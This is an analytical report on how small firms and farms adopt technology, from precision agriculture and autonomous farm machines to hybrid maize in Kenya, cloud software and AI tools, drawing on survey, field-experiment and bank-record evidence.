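A tool that cuts costs has the same value at any margin. If it costs $12,000 and saves $15,000 of bookkeeping, the firm is $3,000 better off whether it sells groceries or legal advice. The gain is a larger share of the grocer's profit. Thin margins alone should therefore not discourage this kind of automation, provided the firm can pay for the tool and survive if it fails.

Farming shows how often thin margins and small size coincide. The US Department of Agriculture reports each farm's operating profit margin, the share of gross income that remains as profit after an allowance for the family's unpaid work. This is different from the contribution margin, since it also counts costs that do not change with sales, and it is a better guide to whether a farm can absorb a loss. Lim, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance*, give these figures for family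 farms in 2023:

| Farm's yearly revenue and operator | Margin below 10% | Margin above 25% | Have debt | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $350,000, retired | 66% | 21% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Under $350,000, main job elsewhere | 71% | 13% | 24.1% | 5.2% |
| Under $150,000, main job farming | 85% | 10% | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| $150,000–$349,999, main job farming | 52% | 29% | 58.7% | 5.7% |
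| $350,000–$999,999 | 39% | 37% | 67.6% | 5.6% |
| $1 million–$4,999,999 | 34% | 42% | 74.6% | 5.9% |
| $5 million or more | 29% | 42% | 79.5% | 5.8% |

The newest edition, *America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lacy, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), reports similar results for 2024. Margins were below 10 per cent at 71 per cent of all farms, up from 69 per cent a year earlier, and at 82 per cent of farms run by full-time farmers with the lowest sales. By contrast, 76 per cent of the very largest family farms had margins above 10 per cent.

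The overlap between small farms and low-margin farms is far from complete. In 2023, one in ten of the low-sales farms had a margin above 25 per cent, while 29 per cent of the very largest had one below 10 per cent. The direction of cause is also unclear, since large farms may earn more partly because they already own the machinery that small ones lack. A retired couple who keep cattle for pleasure may also have a poor margin without being short of money.

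### Credit, reserves and waiting

The table gives little sign that small farms pay more to borrow. Average interest rates ranged only from 5.2 to 5.9 per cent, and the two groups of largest farms paid slightly more than most of the small ones. But these rates cover only loans that lenders granted, so they don't measure how many small farmers were refused or never applied.

A higher interest rate would make only a moderate difference. If the buyer of the $15,000 guidance system paid 15 per cent instead of 8, the break-even size would rise from 793 to 912 acres. A shorter payback period has a larger effect, because a farmer at 8 per cent who needs the system to pay for itself in two years instead of five has a break-even size of about 1,570 acres. An owner with a loan to renew or a lease about to expire may well need to recover the money that quickly.

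Reserves matter because some technology fails. If a firm with sales of $1 million and an operating margin of 3 per cent spends $12,000 on software that turns out to be useless, it loses 40 per cent of its yearly profit. A firm with the same sales and a 15 per cent margin would lose 8 per cent. The low-margin firm may sensibly refuse a purchase that would pay on average.

A small business may also do better by waiting, even when buying now passes the break-even test. Suppose the software has an even chance of bringing savings worth $30,000 over its life or none at all. Buying it now for $12,000 yields an average gain of $3,000. If the owner waits a year to see how it works for a neighbour, and buys only if it succeeds, the average gain is $9,000, or about $8,300 after discounting at 8 per cent.

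A large chain can try the software in one of its 300 shops and learn nearly as much as the owner of a single shop, who would have to risk the whole business to try it. Small firms therefore depend more on each other's experience, but if they all wait for a neighbour to go first, none of them learns anything. A trial period or a monthly contract lets a small firm test the software without committing much money, which may be as important an advantage of renting as the lower price.

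Falling prices give firms of any size a reason to delay. A farm of 1,000 acres would gain $1,243 a year by buying the guidance system at $15,000. If the farmer expects the price to halve next year, waiting costs the farmer that $1,243 but then saves $1,878 a year for five years. When equipment prices are falling quickly, adoption can therefore be low partly because many farmers who intend to buy have correctly calculated that they should wait.

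American grain farming offers a rough test of whether margins matter apart from size, because margins there changed a great deal within a few years. Ward's *Precision Agriculture Investment* reports that strong returns on Midwestern field crops from 2006 to 2012, together with tax breaks on equipment, encouraged farmers to buy precision technology. Over the next four years margins deteriorated and farmers began to reconsider such purchases. Most farms cannot have changed size enough in that time to explain the shift. But lower crop prices also reduce the value of any extra yield, so the technology was worth less to farmers when they also had less money to spend on it.

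## Who uses precision agriculture, and does it pay?

Seven in ten large American crop farms use satellite guidance to steer their machinery, compared with fewer than one in ten small farms. Most of the evidence suggests that the equipment earns its owners rather little, so many of the farms without it may be losing nothing.

### How the technologies work

Guidance autosteering keeps a tractor, sprayer or harvester on planned lines by satellite and leaves the driver free to watch the other equipment.

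A yield monitor measures the crop during harvest. *Farm Profits and Adoption of Precision Agriculture* (Schimmelpfennig, 2016) describes a kind in which grain leaving the combine harvester's elevator hits a sensor that measures its mass, while the device records the combine's position. Software turns the readings into a yield map, which shows how much each part of the field produced. Soil maps show how acidity, nutrients or texture vary across the field. They are based on laboratory tests of soil samples, or on sensors that measure how well the ground conducts electricity.

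In variable-rate application, a controller uses such maps to adjust how much seed, fertiliser or pesticide the machine releases as it crosses the field. The farmer still has to interpret the map. A poor corner might need more fertiliser to raise its yield, or less because the extra crop would never cover the cost.

Milking robots do most or all of the work of milking. A cow walks into a stall, where a robot arm cleans her teats and attaches the milking cups, so nobody has to be in the parlour at fixed hours.

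### Adoption by size of farm

In 2023 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked farmers across the country about this range of technologies for the first time. Lim and colleagues divide the family farms by yearly revenue into small (under $350,000), midsize (up to $1 million) and large-scale. Among farms that harvested crops, 9 per cent of small ones used autosteering, compared with 52 per cent of midsize and 70 per cent of large-scale ones. For variable-rate application, the shares were 5, 32 and 45 per cent. Thirteen per cent of small crop farms and 68 per cent of large-scale ones used yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps.

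Some technologies are uncommon even on the largest farms. Drones were used on 12 per cent of large-scale crop farms, and 19 per cent of large-scale farms that produced milk had milking robots.

Many small farms, such as those of retired people who still farm a little, are not really competing with large ones. Only 5 per cent of retirees' crop farms used yield or soil monitoring. Someone who grows hay on 40 acres in retirement has little reason to map the yield. Comparing all small farms with large ones therefore overstates the adoption gap between small and large farms that are trying to make a living.

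The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts farms or land, because most of the grain can come from satellite-guided machines even if most farms have none. Small family farms are 86 per cent of American farms, but they work 41 per cent of the farmland and produce 17 per cent of the output by value. According to Schimmelpfennig, 29 per cent of corn farms used guidance in 2010, but those farms had 54 per cent of the cropland. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, which follows adoption up to 2019, reports that automated guidance was used on well over half the acreage of six major crops.

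The 2023 survey also asked adopters for their reasons, and they could give more than one:

| Reason for adopting | Yield monitors, yield or soil maps | Autosteering | Variable-rate application | Robotic milking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise yields | 55% | 31% | 58% | 26% |
| Spend less on inputs | 41% | 28% | 62% | 8% |
| Save labour time | 23% | 50% | 22% | 77% |
| Reduce operator fatigue | 14% | 64% | 12% | 41% |
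| Came standard on equipment | 33% | 21% | 11% | Not applicable |

The most common reason for using autosteering was to reduce tiredness, a benefit that does not appear in a farm's accounts. A farmer who finishes a 14-hour day of sowing less exhausted may think the system is worth having even if it does not increase profit.

A third of the farms with yield monitors or maps said that the technology came as standard on their equipment, so some may never have decided to adopt it. Farms that replace their machinery often are more likely to acquire it this way. Because some farms get the technology by default, adoption is a poor guide to how intensively they use it. The table covers only adopters, so it has no data on why other farms held back.

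### Did adoption fall after 2023?

Every two years, USDA also asks farms whether they used any precision practice in the previous 12 months. This broader question covers livestock as well as crops, and practices range from satellite guidance to electronic tagging of animals. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that the share of farms using any fell from 27 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2025. The country has about 1.9 million farms, so a real fall of that size would mean some 94,000 fewer users, a loss of nearly a fifth.

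Tight finances are one possible cause. RFD-TV's *Farm Technology Investment Questions Grow with Tight Margins*, a trade news item that draws on a farm lender, reports that farmers are asking which tools can pay for themselves. The first survey also followed a good year, 2023, when inflation-adjusted farm income was 11 per cent above its average for the previous ten years.

But farm finances do not seem to have worsened enough to explain such a fall. The share of farms with operating margins below 10 per cent rose by only two percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Farmers' confidence was climbing before the 2025 survey. *The Role of Technology in Improving Farm Profitability* (Langemeier, Fiechter and Mintert, 2025) reports that a monthly index of farmers' confidence rose from 88 in September 2024 to 152 in February 2025.

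Hard times also discourage buying equipment more than using it. A farmer short of cash may put off replacing a tractor, but has no reason to switch off the guidance in the old one. Some would save money by cancelling a signal subscription or a contractor's soil mapping, and would drop out of the count if that was their only precision practice. But this seems unlikely to have happened on the scale reported in the main grain states, where use fell from 54 to 42 per cent of farms in Iowa, from 55 to 41 in Nebraska and from 49 to 34 in Kansas.

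A change in the survey is a better explanation. According to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership) Methodology and Quality Measures* (2025), the 2023 figure came from the agency's June Area Survey, to which 54.0 per cent of about 30,500 farms responded. For 2025 the agency moved the question to a survey of land values, to which only 35.8 per cent of about 28,500 farms responded.

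The five-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The agency gives no margin of error for precision agriculture, but it gives one for a similar item, the share of farms that market their products online. If the precision agriculture figures are about as reliable, the margin on the fall is less than two points either way. Figures for single states are much less reliable, so New Jersey's drop from 27 to 9 per cent may be largely noise.

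Non-response could explain the whole fall. Suppose that 27 per cent of farms still used precision practices in 2025, but that only 29 per cent of users returned the form, compared with 38 per cent of non-users. The overall response rate would be close to 35.8 per cent, and the survey estimate of use would be 22 per cent. The agency adjusts for non-response by state and by groups of counties with similar land values, but this would not correct for different response rates among users and non-users in the same area. Farmers with the most land and machinery may well be the busiest between late April and early July, when the forms go out.

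Ownership of computers and smartphones hardly changed between the two surveys, so the second sample was not obviously less comfortable with technology. But the share of farms buying supplies online rose from 32 to 50 per cent, and in South Carolina from 22 to 57. Habits rarely change that fast, so something about the new survey probably altered the answers. That probably explains most of the fall in precision agriculture, though a small real decline is possible. The next survey, due in 2027, will be easier to interpret if the agency keeps the new method.

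### What adopters earn from it

Farmers who use precision technology make more money than those who don't, but mostly for other reasons. Schimmelpfennig found that on corn farms in 2010, users earned $66 more per acre in operating profit (revenue minus running costs). They also farmed 479 more acres on average, and large farms tend to be more profitable with or without the technology.

To separate the two effects, Schimmelpfennig estimated two linked equations, one for which farms adopt and one for how profitable they are. By these estimates, mapping raised operating profit by 2.8 per cent, guidance by 2.5 per cent and variable-rate application by 1.1 per cent. After overheads, including machinery and the value of the family's own labour, the gains were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1 per cent. At the sample's average profits, guidance was worth about $8.60 an acre before overheads and $1.30 after them,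 which comes to $260 a year for a 200-acre farm.

These estimates are old and also fragile, since different corrections to the model might have changed them. The estimated effect on operating profit was negative at first and became positive only after corrections for the link between the model's equations and for including farm size in both.

A simpler comparison in the same data suggests that guidance may save small farms more time per acre than large ones. On corn farms with 140 to 400 acres of cropland, unpaid family labour was worth $24.79 an acre with guidance and $39.08 without it. On farms of more than 1,200 acres, the difference was only $3.46 an acre. If guidance caused the whole difference on small farms, a farm with 300 acres of corn would save about $4,300 of the family's time a year, nearly the $4,757 annual cost of the system in the earlier break-even example. Guidance probably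 caused only part of the difference, since the farms that bought it may already have been better equipped.

The best recent evidence comes from Kansas, because it compares each farm with itself. Fiechter, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *Farm Efficiency and Precision Agriculture Technology*, used the accounts of 570 farms between 2002 and 2022. Their measure of overall efficiency is

efficiency = lowest cost of earning the farm's revenue / what the farm actually spent

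The estimate of the lowest cost for each year is based on the farms that earned the most that year for what they spent on land, labour, capital and other inputs. A farm that spent $1 million scored 0.3 if the best performers could have earned the same revenue for $300,000. The median farm scored between 0.2 and 0.35, depending on the year. Scores that low suggest that a few exceptional or lucky farms set the standard.

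They then fitted the equation

Eᵢₜ = α + βBᵢₜ + δᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

where Eᵢₜ is the efficiency of farm i in year t and Bᵢₜ records which bundle of technologies it was using. The term δᵢ absorbs whatever stays the same about a farm, such as good soil or an able manager, and τₜ absorbs whatever affected all farms that year. The remaining term, εᵢₜ, is noise. The coefficient β therefore compares a farm's efficiency while it used a bundle with the same farm's efficiency when it used none.

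Of the seventeen bundles common enough to examine, only two were associated with a clear average gain in efficiency. The gain was 2.2 percentage points for guidance alone and 3.9 points for a yield monitor combined with grid soil sampling (testing the soil at regular intervals across the field). For a farm with an efficiency score of 0.30, a 2.2-point gain is equivalent to earning the same revenue at about 7 per cent lower cost. That is a large gain for a steering system, and Fiechter and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from the new tractor that the guidance came with.

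The other fifteen bundles may still have had small benefits. Fiechter and colleagues included any bundle that made up at least 0.5 per cent of their 7,245 yearly records, so the rarest had only about 36. Weather and prices also affect revenue, so gains as small as those Schimmelpfennig found would be hard to detect in so few records. The results are therefore stronger evidence against large, general benefits than against modest ones.

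Less efficient farms gained more. In the bottom quarter, five technology bundles were associated with higher efficiency, with gains ranging from 2.1 points for guidance to 5.9 for the yield monitor with soil sampling. The other three of these five bundles each combined at least four technologies. Near the middle, only guidance was associated with higher efficiency, and in the top quarter no bundle was. Fiechter and colleagues interpret this as weaker farms catching up by using technology to achieve what others had already achieved through good management.

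That reading is plausible but uncertain. One or two of the seventeen bundles would pass the study's loosest statistical threshold by chance. The equation also includes a term for each farm's usual efficiency, so the bottom quarter may partly consist of bad years on ordinary farms rather than farms that always do badly.

A farm can also be inefficient without being small. Farms join the Kansas association by choice, and such groups tend to attract larger businesses. The study is therefore good evidence that a well-run commercial farm loses little by holding off on precision agriculture, but weak evidence that the same is true of a 200-acre farm.

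### Technology that needs interpreting

Fiechter (2026), in *Extracting Value from Precision Agriculture Technology is Difficult*, calls guidance an "embodied" technology, because the knowledge is built into the machine, and calls yield monitors and soil sampling "information-intensive". Guidance starts to save fuel and seed as soon as a farmer switches it on, but a yield map saves nothing until someone works out why part of a field did badly and changes what happens there the next year.

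The difference helps explain why so many farmers own equipment they do not fully use. In 2010, 48 per cent of corn farms had a yield monitor but only 25 per cent made yield maps from its data, so about half the farms with a monitor collected data without mapping it. Variable-rate application was used on 19 per cent of corn farms.

In the Kansas results, the two successful bundles were guidance, which is embodied, and an information-intensive bundle, which had the larger gain. Fiechter suggests that yield monitors and soil sampling have been on sale long enough for farmers to learn how to profit from them. If so, newer tools that produce information may appear unprofitable for years before they start to pay, and studies that average over a farm's whole period of use will understate what experienced users gain.

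Interpreting a map is also a fixed cost, since it takes about as long for a small field as for a large one. Small farms can hire someone to do it, but that is expensive per acre. In Schimmelpfennig's data, small corn farms that used mapping spent $47.26 an acre on contractors of all kinds, compared with $20.17 on small farms that did not map and $17.39 on large farms that did. Part of the extra spending probably went to making the maps rather than interpreting them.

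### Machines without drivers

Autonomous machines go further than guidance because they need no driver in the cab. *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) simulates their use on an Indiana farm growing maize and soybeans on 2,610 hectares (about 6,450 acres). The main comparisons all use the same tractors, sprayer and combine, either with drivers or with hardware and software added to make them autonomous. A computer model finds the most profitable timetable for planting and harvest, given the available labour and the days when the ground is fit to work, and calculates the return to the owner's labour, land, management and risk.

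With workers available at $30 an hour, the farm earned more using conventional machines than autonomous ones. In the scenario Strine and colleagues thought most likely in the short term, the autonomous machines worked 18 hours a day instead of 12 but were only 80 per cent as efficient in the field. The farm used four of them, each with $40,000 of hardware, and the manufacturer charged $7.41 a hectare for each field operation. Hired labour fell from 1,536 hours to 131, but the farm still earned $63.41 a hectare less. Under the most favourable assumptions, with machines as efficient as a human driver and a fee of $2.47, it earned $7.70 less.

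The result depended on the fee. Without it, the farm gained $4.68 a hectare in the likely scenario and $15.02 in the favourable one. Whether autonomy pays on such a farm therefore depends partly on how manufacturers charge for it. A subscription spreads the supplier's price over the years, but it is charged on every hectare, so a larger farm cannot lower its cost per hectare as it can with hardware.

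Both scenarios assume that each machine needs a person's attention for only six minutes an hour. Every scenario that came close to making a profit assumed this little supervision. If the machines stopped at every fallen branch, or a regulator required someone to watch them constantly, most of the labour saving would disappear.

A severe labour shortage reverses the result. When no workers could be hired at any price, the owner of the conventional machines could work only 1,084 hectares and left the rest idle, while still paying for machinery bought for the whole farm. Autonomous machines let the owner farm all of it and earn about $1,550 more per hectare in the likely scenario. Real shortages are seldom that complete. Where workers are available but expensive, Strine and colleagues calculate that labour would have to cost more than $44 an hour before autonomy paid, even with the best machines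 and the lowest prices. Autonomous machines might therefore pay in regions where seasonal workers have become very hard to find, even if they don't pay elsewhere.

Some owners might accept a lower income to avoid managing workers. In the likely scenario, one person could run all 2,610 hectares without hired help for a return of about $213,000 a year. Strine and colleagues cite similar findings for robotic milking, which some dairy farmers adopt mainly for a more flexible day.

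The machines could also make large farms larger. In the likely scenario, the modeled total return of an expanded farm using them was about $107,000 a year higher than that of an expanded conventional farm. Including the cost of extra wear on the machinery turned that gain into a loss of about $85,000. Only nearly perfect machines made expansion pay both with and without that cost.

### Small robots and small fields

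There is a good argument that automation will eventually help small farms more than large ones. Farm machines grew large partly because each needs a driver, and one driver can cover more land with a wider implement. Without drivers, several small robots could do the work of one large tractor. A farm could buy one or two and add more as needed, and a breakdown would stop only part of the work. Small machines also compact the soil less and turn more easily in corners.

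Strine and colleagues cite economic models for Switzerland, the United States, Britain, Greece and Brazil in which groups of small robots compete with conventional machinery. In these models, small and medium-sized farms reach production costs that only large farms could achieve before. They also cite a 2025 thesis by Herron that found small machines cheaper than large autonomous ones for growing grain. Most of the roughly 350 start-ups developing crop robots work on fairly small machines, while the big manufacturers concentrate on large ones.

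However, the cameras, sensors and software cost about the same for a small robot as for a large tractor, which spreads that cost over more hectares. The favourable models also assume that farmers buy their robots outright. A per-hectare charge, like the one that undermined the case for autonomy in Indiana, could also undermine the case for small robots.

Field size matters separately from farm size. No country yet allows autonomous farm machines on public roads, so someone has to move them between fields and set them up again. The Indiana farm has 48 fields of about 54 hectares each, so covering them all takes 47 moves. A 100-hectare farm divided into two-hectare fields needs 49. If each move takes half an hour, moving the robot takes nearly 15 minutes per hectare on the small farm and about 30 seconds per hectare on the large one.

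When Strine and colleagues enlarged the Indiana fields further, from 54 to 81 hectares, the return to autonomy changed by less than 20 cents a hectare, presumably because moving between fields was already a small part of the work. The disadvantage is concentrated among farms with very small or scattered fields. Robots that turn easily would also be most useful on these farms, so the outcome depends on whether they save more time within fields than they lose between them. For now, the evidence on small robots comes mostly from models, which show what the robots might do for small farms at prices and levels of supervision that are not yet available to farmers.

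### Hybrid maize in Kenya

Average returns can hide large differences between farmers. The clearest evidence comes from hybrid maize seed, a much simpler technology than precision agriculture. The seed, often combined with fertiliser, raised yields by 40 to 100 per cent in Kenyan field trials, but many farmers did not plant it. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, the working-paper version of a study published in 2011, Suri (2009) used data on about 1,200 households from 1997 to 2004 to examine whether these farmers were making a mistake.

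About 90 per cent of the households had planted hybrid seed at some time, so ignorance does not explain why some were not using it. On average, they had first planted it 19 years earlier. At least 30 per cent started or stopped using it from one survey to the next, while the overall adoption rate stayed about the same.

In Suri's model, a farmer plants hybrid seed when

Yᴴ − Yᴺ > A + Δ

where Yᴴ and Yᴺ are the harvests per acre from hybrid and ordinary seed, A is the cost of getting hold of the hybrid, and Δ is the extra price of the seed and the fertiliser that goes with it, all measured in maize. Suppose the hybrid yields five more bags an acre and its seed and fertiliser cost three. The farmer gains two bags if a shop is nearby, and loses if reaching one costs more than two.

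Suri estimates an average gain in yield of 60 per cent, but some farmers could have gained 150 per cent while many would have gained nothing or lost. Most of those who planted hybrid every year had good returns, though not the highest. The households that kept switching gained almost nothing either way, so not adopting was a sensible choice for them, and a small change in the price or supply of seed was enough to change their minds.

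The small group of farmers with the highest potential gains did not plant hybrid seed either. They lived far from seed and fertiliser sellers, and the cost of getting supplies cancelled most of the benefit. Their estimated gain of 150 per cent is the least certain of Suri's results, because it depends on a model of what they would have harvested from seed they were not using.

Bird (2020), in *Filling a niche*, suggests that farmers may lack varieties suited to local conditions, which is compatible with Suri's explanation. A farmer whose land gains nothing from the hybrids on sale might gain a good deal from one bred for that district.

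Some Kenyan farmers did forgo profitable technology. Suri describes an experiment by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson in which farmers could commit at harvest to buying fertiliser, instead of waiting until planting. The offer raised adoption by 17 per cent, about as much as a half-price subsidy. Its timing should not matter to farmers with nothing to gain from fertiliser, so at least those who responded had been going without something they wanted.

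An adoption survey would count all of these households as non-users, although they needed different things. Kenya fixed a single national price for hybrid seed, which gave dealers little reason to open shops far from the main markets. Cutting that price would have led some farmers who gained almost nothing from the seed to buy it, while those who could gain most would still have been far from a shop.

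## Why do small businesses take up software late, and is AI different?

Small businesses have tended to take up software later than large ones, even though it is easy to buy. A business with an internet connection can subscribe to a bookkeeping program in minutes, while a Kenyan farmer may have to travel a long way to buy hybrid seed. But the subscription fee is often the smallest part of the cost, because someone in the business also has to spend time choosing the program, putting the records in order and changing how people work. Small firms have taken up AI tools unusually fast, but mostly in forms that require little of this extra work.

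### What software costs besides its price

Suppose a plumber with two employees subscribes to a scheduling and invoicing program for $30 a month, or $360 a year. Before using it, the owner has to compare products, copy several hundred customers out of a paper diary, correct the addresses and set standard prices. That takes 60 hours, and each employee spends another ten learning the system. If the owner's time is worth $40 an hour and the employees' $25, setup costs $2,900, about eight times the annual subscription. If the program then saves the owner an hour a week, that time is worth about $2,000 a year, or $1,640 after the subscription, so it takes about 21 months to recover the setup cost.

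A technology yields little without training, records and changes in working practice, which economists call complementary investment. Some of this work grows with the firm, since a company with 200 employees has to train 200 people. But choosing a program and working out new routines can take nearly as long for three people as for 200. The larger company can also give the job to someone in its office, while the owner of a three-person plumbing firm has to do it in the evenings or turn away paid work.

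*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) analysed more than 8,500 written answers that American firms with fewer than 500 employees gave the Federal Reserve in autumn 2024. Many of those interested in AI said they lacked the time to explore it or train staff. One had old equipment and was already struggling with the cost of upgrades and the training that came with them. Another wrote, "I don't know how, and there is nobody to teach me." Some owners complained about price, although many tools had free versions. It was unclear whether these owners had rejected the free versions or never heard of them.

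*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2023–24 in which 50.5 per cent of firms using AI had made no changes to accommodate it. About a fifth had trained staff, a fifth had developed new workflows, and only 8 per cent had changed how they collected or managed data. But among firms that expected to use AI in the following six months, 41.9 per cent planned to train staff and 37.6 per cent planned to develop new workflows. The lower figures for current users may therefore reflect how early they were in using AI rather than how easy it is to adopt.

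### From buying servers to renting them

Cloud computing gives the best evidence on what happens when software no longer requires a large purchase. It lets a firm run programs and store data on a supplier's machines over the internet. Before the cloud, a firm that wanted a shared customer database had to buy a server and licences, find someone to maintain them, and guess how much capacity it would need in five years.

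Renting software changes a firm's risk more than its total cost. Suppose a server and licences cost $10,000, and the equivalent cloud service costs $200 a month. Over five years the cloud service costs more, at $12,000. But a firm that gives up after six months has spent only $1,200 on it, while a firm that bought the server and licences has spent $10,000, minus what it gets for reselling the server. This difference matters most to new firms, which often close or change direction, and to firms with little cash.

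DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2020), in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, studied how moving to the cloud affected British firms. Firms that are already growing have more reason to adopt the cloud, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether the cloud caused their growth. The study instead used the arrival of fast fibre broadband, which made the cloud more practical and reached different postcodes at different times. Cloud adoption led young firms to grow. Among older firms, it had more effect on where people worked, with jobs moving away from headquarters.

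The method works only if fibre affects growth mainly through the cloud, and firms can use a faster connection for other things. But the split between young and old firms is what one would expect if upfront purchases had been holding new firms back. Older firms had usually bought servers already, and their staff had built routines around them.

Evidence from Denmark suggests that moving to the cloud helps firms start using AI but not use it widely. A firm that moves still has to clean up its customer list and train its staff.

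### What predicts adoption and what predicts breadth

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links two surveys of Danish firms, from 2023 and 2024, to official registers of each firm's accounts and employees. The surveys covered private firms with at least five employees and drew about 4,200 complete responses, a response rate of around one in five. About 31 per cent of firms used "core AI", meaning machine learning, language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. Another 23 per cent did not know whether they did, and the analysis counts them as non-users. About half of firms used generative AI in 2024.

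They estimated the chance that firm j had adopted as

Pr(AIⱼ = 1) = Λ(Zⱼδ + Xⱼβ + θₛ + γₚ)

where Zⱼ describes the firm, including its size and digital records, and Xⱼ describes its workforce. The terms θₛ and γₚ absorb differences between industries and provinces, and the logistic function Λ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For firms that had adopted, they then estimated the number of advanced technologies in use from the same characteristics. Any characteristic that predicts the first result but not the second helps a firm to begin without helping it to go further.

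Size predicted both. A firm with 10 per cent more employees was about half a percentage point more likely to use core AI. Digital records also strongly predicted both. Pulito and colleagues scored each firm from 0 to 18 on how far it stored information digitally in six areas, such as finance and customer feedback. A firm one standard deviation higher on this scale had an 8 to 10 percentage point higher chance of adoption, about the same difference as having five to seven times as many employees. A small firm with good digital records may therefore be better placed to adopt AI than a much larger one that keeps its records on paper.

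Reliance on the cloud predicted whether a firm adopted core or generative AI, but not how many technologies it went on to use. Similarly, firms with more graduates outside science and engineering were more likely to use generative AI, but among firms already using core AI, broader use was associated with higher average wages instead. Pulito and colleagues take wages as a sign of the general quality of the workforce, but a firm that pays well may also have more money to spend on technology.

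These are associations, and the strongest is open to doubt. The researchers took the figures on staff and accounts from 2022, before the surveys, but firms reported their digital records and cloud services in the same questionnaire as their use of AI. A firm may have digitised its records because it was adopting AI, and some cloud services come with AI built in.

The paper's raw figures on firm size conflict. In one chart, around 40 per cent of the smallest firms used core AI, compared with 20 per cent of those with more than 100 employees. But adopters had 63 employees on average and non-adopters had 25, which would be hard to explain if the largest firms were the least likely to adopt. The estimates that adjust for industry and region agree with the averages, so the chart is probably wrong.

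In Denmark, more firms were concerned about legal issues (45 per cent) and insufficient infrastructure (40 per cent) than about the cost of buying AI (29 per cent).

### When productivity falls first

Complementary investment can make a firm less productive for a time, because people spend hours on new routines before those routines produce anything. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census data for 2017 and 2021 to estimate that adopting AI reduced American manufacturers' productivity and profits in the short run. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

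The losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from dropping structured management practices, such as systematically tracking production, which suggests that the new technology disrupted routines that had worked. The later gains are less certain than the early losses because they were measured only among early adopters that survived.

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a related paper by the same researchers (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a compulsory survey of about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021. Larger plants and those with structured management were more likely to adopt AI, but plants that had been more productive beforehand were not. The Danish study also found that output per worker was a weak predictor of adoption.

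A temporary loss is especially dangerous for low-margin firms of any size because they have little profit to absorb it. However, factory AI is an extreme case because it involves machinery and production lines. A shop that subscribes to a chatbot has much less to disrupt.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

If small businesses lack expertise, a chatbot might supply it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly assigned owners to receive either a standard written guide to running a business or a mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp using GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

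On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing better at the start gained roughly 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses were doing worse lost roughly 8 to 10 per cent. With half the owners in each group, a 15 per cent gain and an 8 per cent loss would average to a 3.5 per cent gain, which is too small to detect among a few hundred businesses whose takings vary a good deal from month to month.

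Price and installation can't explain this result, because everyone in the first group had the same free tool on a phone they already used. An early analysis of the messages suggested that the struggling owners had asked about harder problems. Alternatively, the better-run businesses may have been better at picking which of the chatbot's plausible ideas suited them. Either way, the chatbot did not replace the owner's judgement.

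Each estimate is fairly imprecise because the sample of 640 was split in two, and the experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A newer system might gather more details about the business before giving advice, or avoid recommending price cuts that would ruin a shop already earning almost nothing on each sale. These changes might help weaker businesses most, but the experiment could not test this.

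### How fast are small firms buying AI?

The best evidence that AI may have broken the pattern of late adoption comes from bank records. Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua (2026), in *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses*, followed 4.6 million small firms with JPMorganChase accounts from 2019 to 2025 and looked for payments to more than 500 AI tools. The share of firms that had ever paid for one rose from 1.7 per cent in 2019 to 4.5 per cent in 2022 and 17.7 per cent by December 2025.

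Newer firms appear to have adopted much faster. Of firms founded in 2019, it took 77 months for 10 per cent to pay for an AI service. Firms founded in 2025 got there in about six months, almost 13 times as fast. Adding those intervals to the founding dates gives a different impression:

| Year founded | Months until 10% had paid for AI | Date reached, if founded in July |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | December 2025 |
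| 2020 | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | August 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | January 2026 |

Every cohort reached 10 per cent adoption at about the same date. The 2019 firms were slow mainly because ChatGPT was not on sale for their first three years. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AI became much easier to buy, but not that new firms take up the same product 13 times faster than old ones. Being new does seem to help somewhat, since firms only a few months old had caught up with six-year-old firms. By the time they started operating, 6.5 per cent of the 2025 firms had paid for AI, compared with 1.2 per cent of the 2019 firms.

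The fall in price is clearer. Firms that first paid for AI in 2019 typically started at about $50 a month, and those that first paid in 2024 started at $20. Because they could subscribe cheaply over the internet, they also didn't need the hardware that earlier technologies required. Wheat and colleagues call the resulting spread unprecedented and compare it with older cases. Personal computers reached 20 per cent of workers three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and the internet went from 20 per cent in its second year to 60 per cent by its seventh. In 2025, three years after generative AI became widely available, 45 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work. That is fast, but the figure covers employees of every kind of organisation, and fewer than one in five of the small firms in the bank's data had ever paid for AI.

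The definition of an adopter also inflates the trend. A firm that paid once in 2023 and cancelled the next month still counts as an adopter in 2025, so the rate can hardly fall. However, the data miss free tools and AI built into other software.

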